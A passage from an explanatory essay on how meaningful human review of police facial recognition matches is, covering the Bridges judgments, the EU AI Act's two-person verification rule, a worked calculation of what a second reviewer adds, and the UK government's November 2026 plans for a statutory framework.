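The acceptance rate therefore can't show whether an officer was meaningfully involved. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide to general data protection law from LOTI, a London public-sector technology body, and the law firm Shoosmiths, offers a better starting point. It says review must be more than a "token gesture" and should be timely, meaningful and competent. For a live alert, that could mean asking whether the officer could see both faces clearly, had time to compare them and was free to reject the match.

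An officer who passes this test may still be bad at comparing faces. An officer who rejects matches only when the two people differ in sex or obviously differ in age is making a real decision, and a court might well accept that as human involvement. But that review would do little to protect someone who closely resembles a wanted person.

### What the judges decided in Bridges

Courts have considered human review most directly in Ed Bridges's case against South Wales Police, which the campaign group Liberty supported. He challenged both the force's general use of live facial recognition and two deployments in Cardiff where he said the cameras had captured him.

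The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020) concerned police use of facial recognition on two days. The first was 21 December 2017, on Queen Street, a busy shopping street. The judgment records that the watchlists contained 919 people and that the system raised ten alerts, two of them wrong. Officers did not intervene after one of the wrong alerts, which implies that they acted on the other. On the second day, at a defence exhibition in March 2018, the system raised one alert, which was correct. Over the two days, review therefore prevented at most one of two wrong stops.

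Bridges lost at first, in the High Court in 2019. The court called the operator's review an "important failsafe" because officers would take no action against anyone unless the operator had formed his own opinion that the faces matched. Bridges also argued that the force had neglected its equality duty, which requires public authorities to consider how their work might discriminate. The judges rejected this argument, partly because the force had no specific reason to suspect bias when it began trialling the technology.

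The High Court's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* notes that an expert, Dr Jain, had found that bias is a feature of common facial recognition systems, but he gave no opinion on whether a human check could correct it.

On 11 August 2020, the Court of Appeal overturned the decision. It allowed three of Bridges's five grounds of appeal and declared that the force's use of the technology had been unlawful. The force had given officers too much discretion over watchlists and locations, carried out an inadequate data protection assessment, and failed in its equality duty. The court dismissed the other two grounds, including the argument that the force's use of the cameras was disproportionate.

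The Court of Appeal did not accept the operator's review as an answer to the equality claim. The equality duty concerned the process the force had to follow, and checking individual matches was no substitute for finding out whether the software was biased. The judges added that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying others. Nobody had shown that this software was biased, but the court thought that relying on the lack of proof put "the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to stop public authorities from overlooking information they should consider.

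Goulding (2021), a set of slides by a Liberty lawyer, quotes the court's finding that the force had "never sought to satisfy themselves" that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. According to Goulding, the duty is at least as important in a trial as in routine use, and a force can't delegate it or rely on broad assurances.

The judges were right to separate reviewing matches from testing the software for bias, because officers can review every alert correctly without noticing that the software works less well for some groups. But the ruling does not stop police from using human review to reduce errors once they have tested the software. Unlike South Wales Police, the Home Office had the national database's algorithm tested for bias, and it responded to the bias found partly by reminding staff to check matches carefully. *Bridges* doesn't settle how much police can rely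 on reviewers after a test has found bias.

### Two people instead of one

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) is more specific. Article 14(5) prohibits anyone using a remote biometric identification system from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's preamble adds that one of them may be the system's operator, and that it may be enough for the system to log their decisions automatically.

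The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the part of the Act that contains it, until December 2027 at the latest.

The Act's two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police could therefore be exempt in cases where a mistaken identification can lead to an arrest. The Act separately forbids police from making decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the software's output, but one reviewer may be enough to satisfy this rule.

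Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warns Britain against copying the EU law, whose safeguards it calls "at best vague and at worst circumventable". That seems fair for the exception to the main rule in Article 14(5), but too harsh for the rule itself, which is clearer than anything in the British Code.

### What a second reviewer adds

The value of the second reviewer depends on whether the two judge the match separately. Suppose, as in the Romford example, that each reviewer accepts 40% of false alerts and 90% of correct ones, and that officers stop someone only if both accept the match.

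| How the second reviewer decides | False alerts both accept | Correct alerts both accept |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 16% | 81% |
| Copies the first half the time | 28% | 85.5% |
| Always copies the first | 40% | 90% |

In the last row, the second reviewer makes no difference, although the log contains two signatures for every stop. The operators in the London van came closer to making one decision than two, because any disagreement ended in an intervention. Even reviewers who never speak to each other will do worse than the first row shows if the same lookalikes fool them both.

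Whether the requirement is disproportionate depends partly on how many matches are wrong. London had about 207 correct alerts for every false one in 2024–25. At that ratio, and with the acceptance rates above, adding an independent second reviewer would let about 78 wanted people go for each extra wrong stop it prevented. London officers reject far fewer correct alerts than this example assumes, so fewer wanted people would be let go in practice. Still, a government could reasonably argue for exempting accurate live systems.

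The case for an exemption is much weaker in retrospective searches. Suppose 60 of 100 candidate lists include the suspect and the other 40 contain only innocent people. One reviewer with the same error rates would report 54 right people and 16 wrong ones. If a second reviewer independently judged each reported match, about 49 right people and 6 wrong ones would remain. The second reviewer would prevent almost ten false leads but lose about five correct ones.

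Requiring the second reviewer to choose from the whole list, instead of judging one suggested match, could give even more protection. The two reviewers would then pass on an innocent person only if they both picked that person.

### Separate review in the street and in the office

On the street, separate review would mean sending the two pictures to the operator and the engagement officer at the same time, and hiding each one's answer from the other until both had decided. Officers would stop the person only if both accepted the match. The handheld devices at Romford also sent alerts to two places at once, but either side could act alone.

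It is hard to decide what officers should do when one of the two reviewers hasn't answered. They could keep the person in sight until both answers arrive, but an officer who has started following someone judges the match under different conditions from a colleague who sees only the pictures.

If the officer also talks to the person before deciding whether the match is correct, the second verification comes after the stop. That could still prevent a wrongful arrest, but Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act forbids any action based on the identification until two people have confirmed it, and a stop is presumably an action.

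In an office, one analyst can review the candidate list and record a choice. A second can then review the original probe image and the same candidates in a different order, without seeing the first analyst's answer. If the second analyst receives only lists from which a colleague has picked someone, they can tell that the first analyst found a match. The force could avoid this by including some lists from which the first analyst picked nobody.

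British police forces could probably staff a second review of every candidate list. Their searches returned about 216,000 lists in the year to March 2026. If each review took ten minutes, the work would take 36,000 hours, or about 23 full-time analysts across all forces.

The investigating officer is a poor choice for the second reviewer because an analyst has usually approved the name before the officer receives it. Someone still has to look for corroborating evidence. Detroit's rules are stronger on this point than the British Code because they require independent evidence before a line-up, and because a court can enforce them.

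### The British plans of November 2026

The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, which opened in December 2025, described the existing legal basis as a "patchwork" of common law, data protection and human rights legislation. The consultation received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 emails, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). On 4 November 2026, the government said it would introduce a dedicated statutory framework, which EconoTimes reports will be part of the Police Reform Bill for England and Wales.

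The framework would give police specific powers and obligations. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies, monitor compliance and enforce standards. In extreme cases, it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office also promises a legal code of practice with rules that all forces "must abide by". This sounds stronger than the current duty to take a code into account.

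The government's announcement mentions a human decision only in a supporting quotation from Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who welcomes "a real police officer making the final decision". He gives this as one reason for confidence in live facial recognition, alongside legal safeguards and independent oversight. The announcement proposes no standard for human review, doesn't mention training for reviewers, and doesn't require corroboration before an arrest.

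The proposals on software are more specific. All technologies that police use would have to undergo rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. This would put much of the lesson of *Bridges* into law. The Home Office says its new algorithm for retrospective searches has been "proven to be highly accurate and without bias" and that forces can start using it in 2027. It does not promise similar tests for reviewers in the announcement.

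Another proposal would allow police to use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. This could help reviewers indirectly. If that belief is well founded, more of the people passing the cameras will be on the watchlist, and a larger share of the alerts will be correct. But the condition is easy to meet, and a busy high street might meet it on most days.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but said they lacked detail in several important areas. He asked which oversight rules would go into the Act and which into the code, and how national technical and operational standards would emerge. He had recently seen forces use live facial recognition in different ways. Standards for review could reduce those differences, for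 example by setting how long an officer has to compare the faces, what training they need and who can overrule them. The bill had not yet reached Parliament when Webster published his statement on 17 November.
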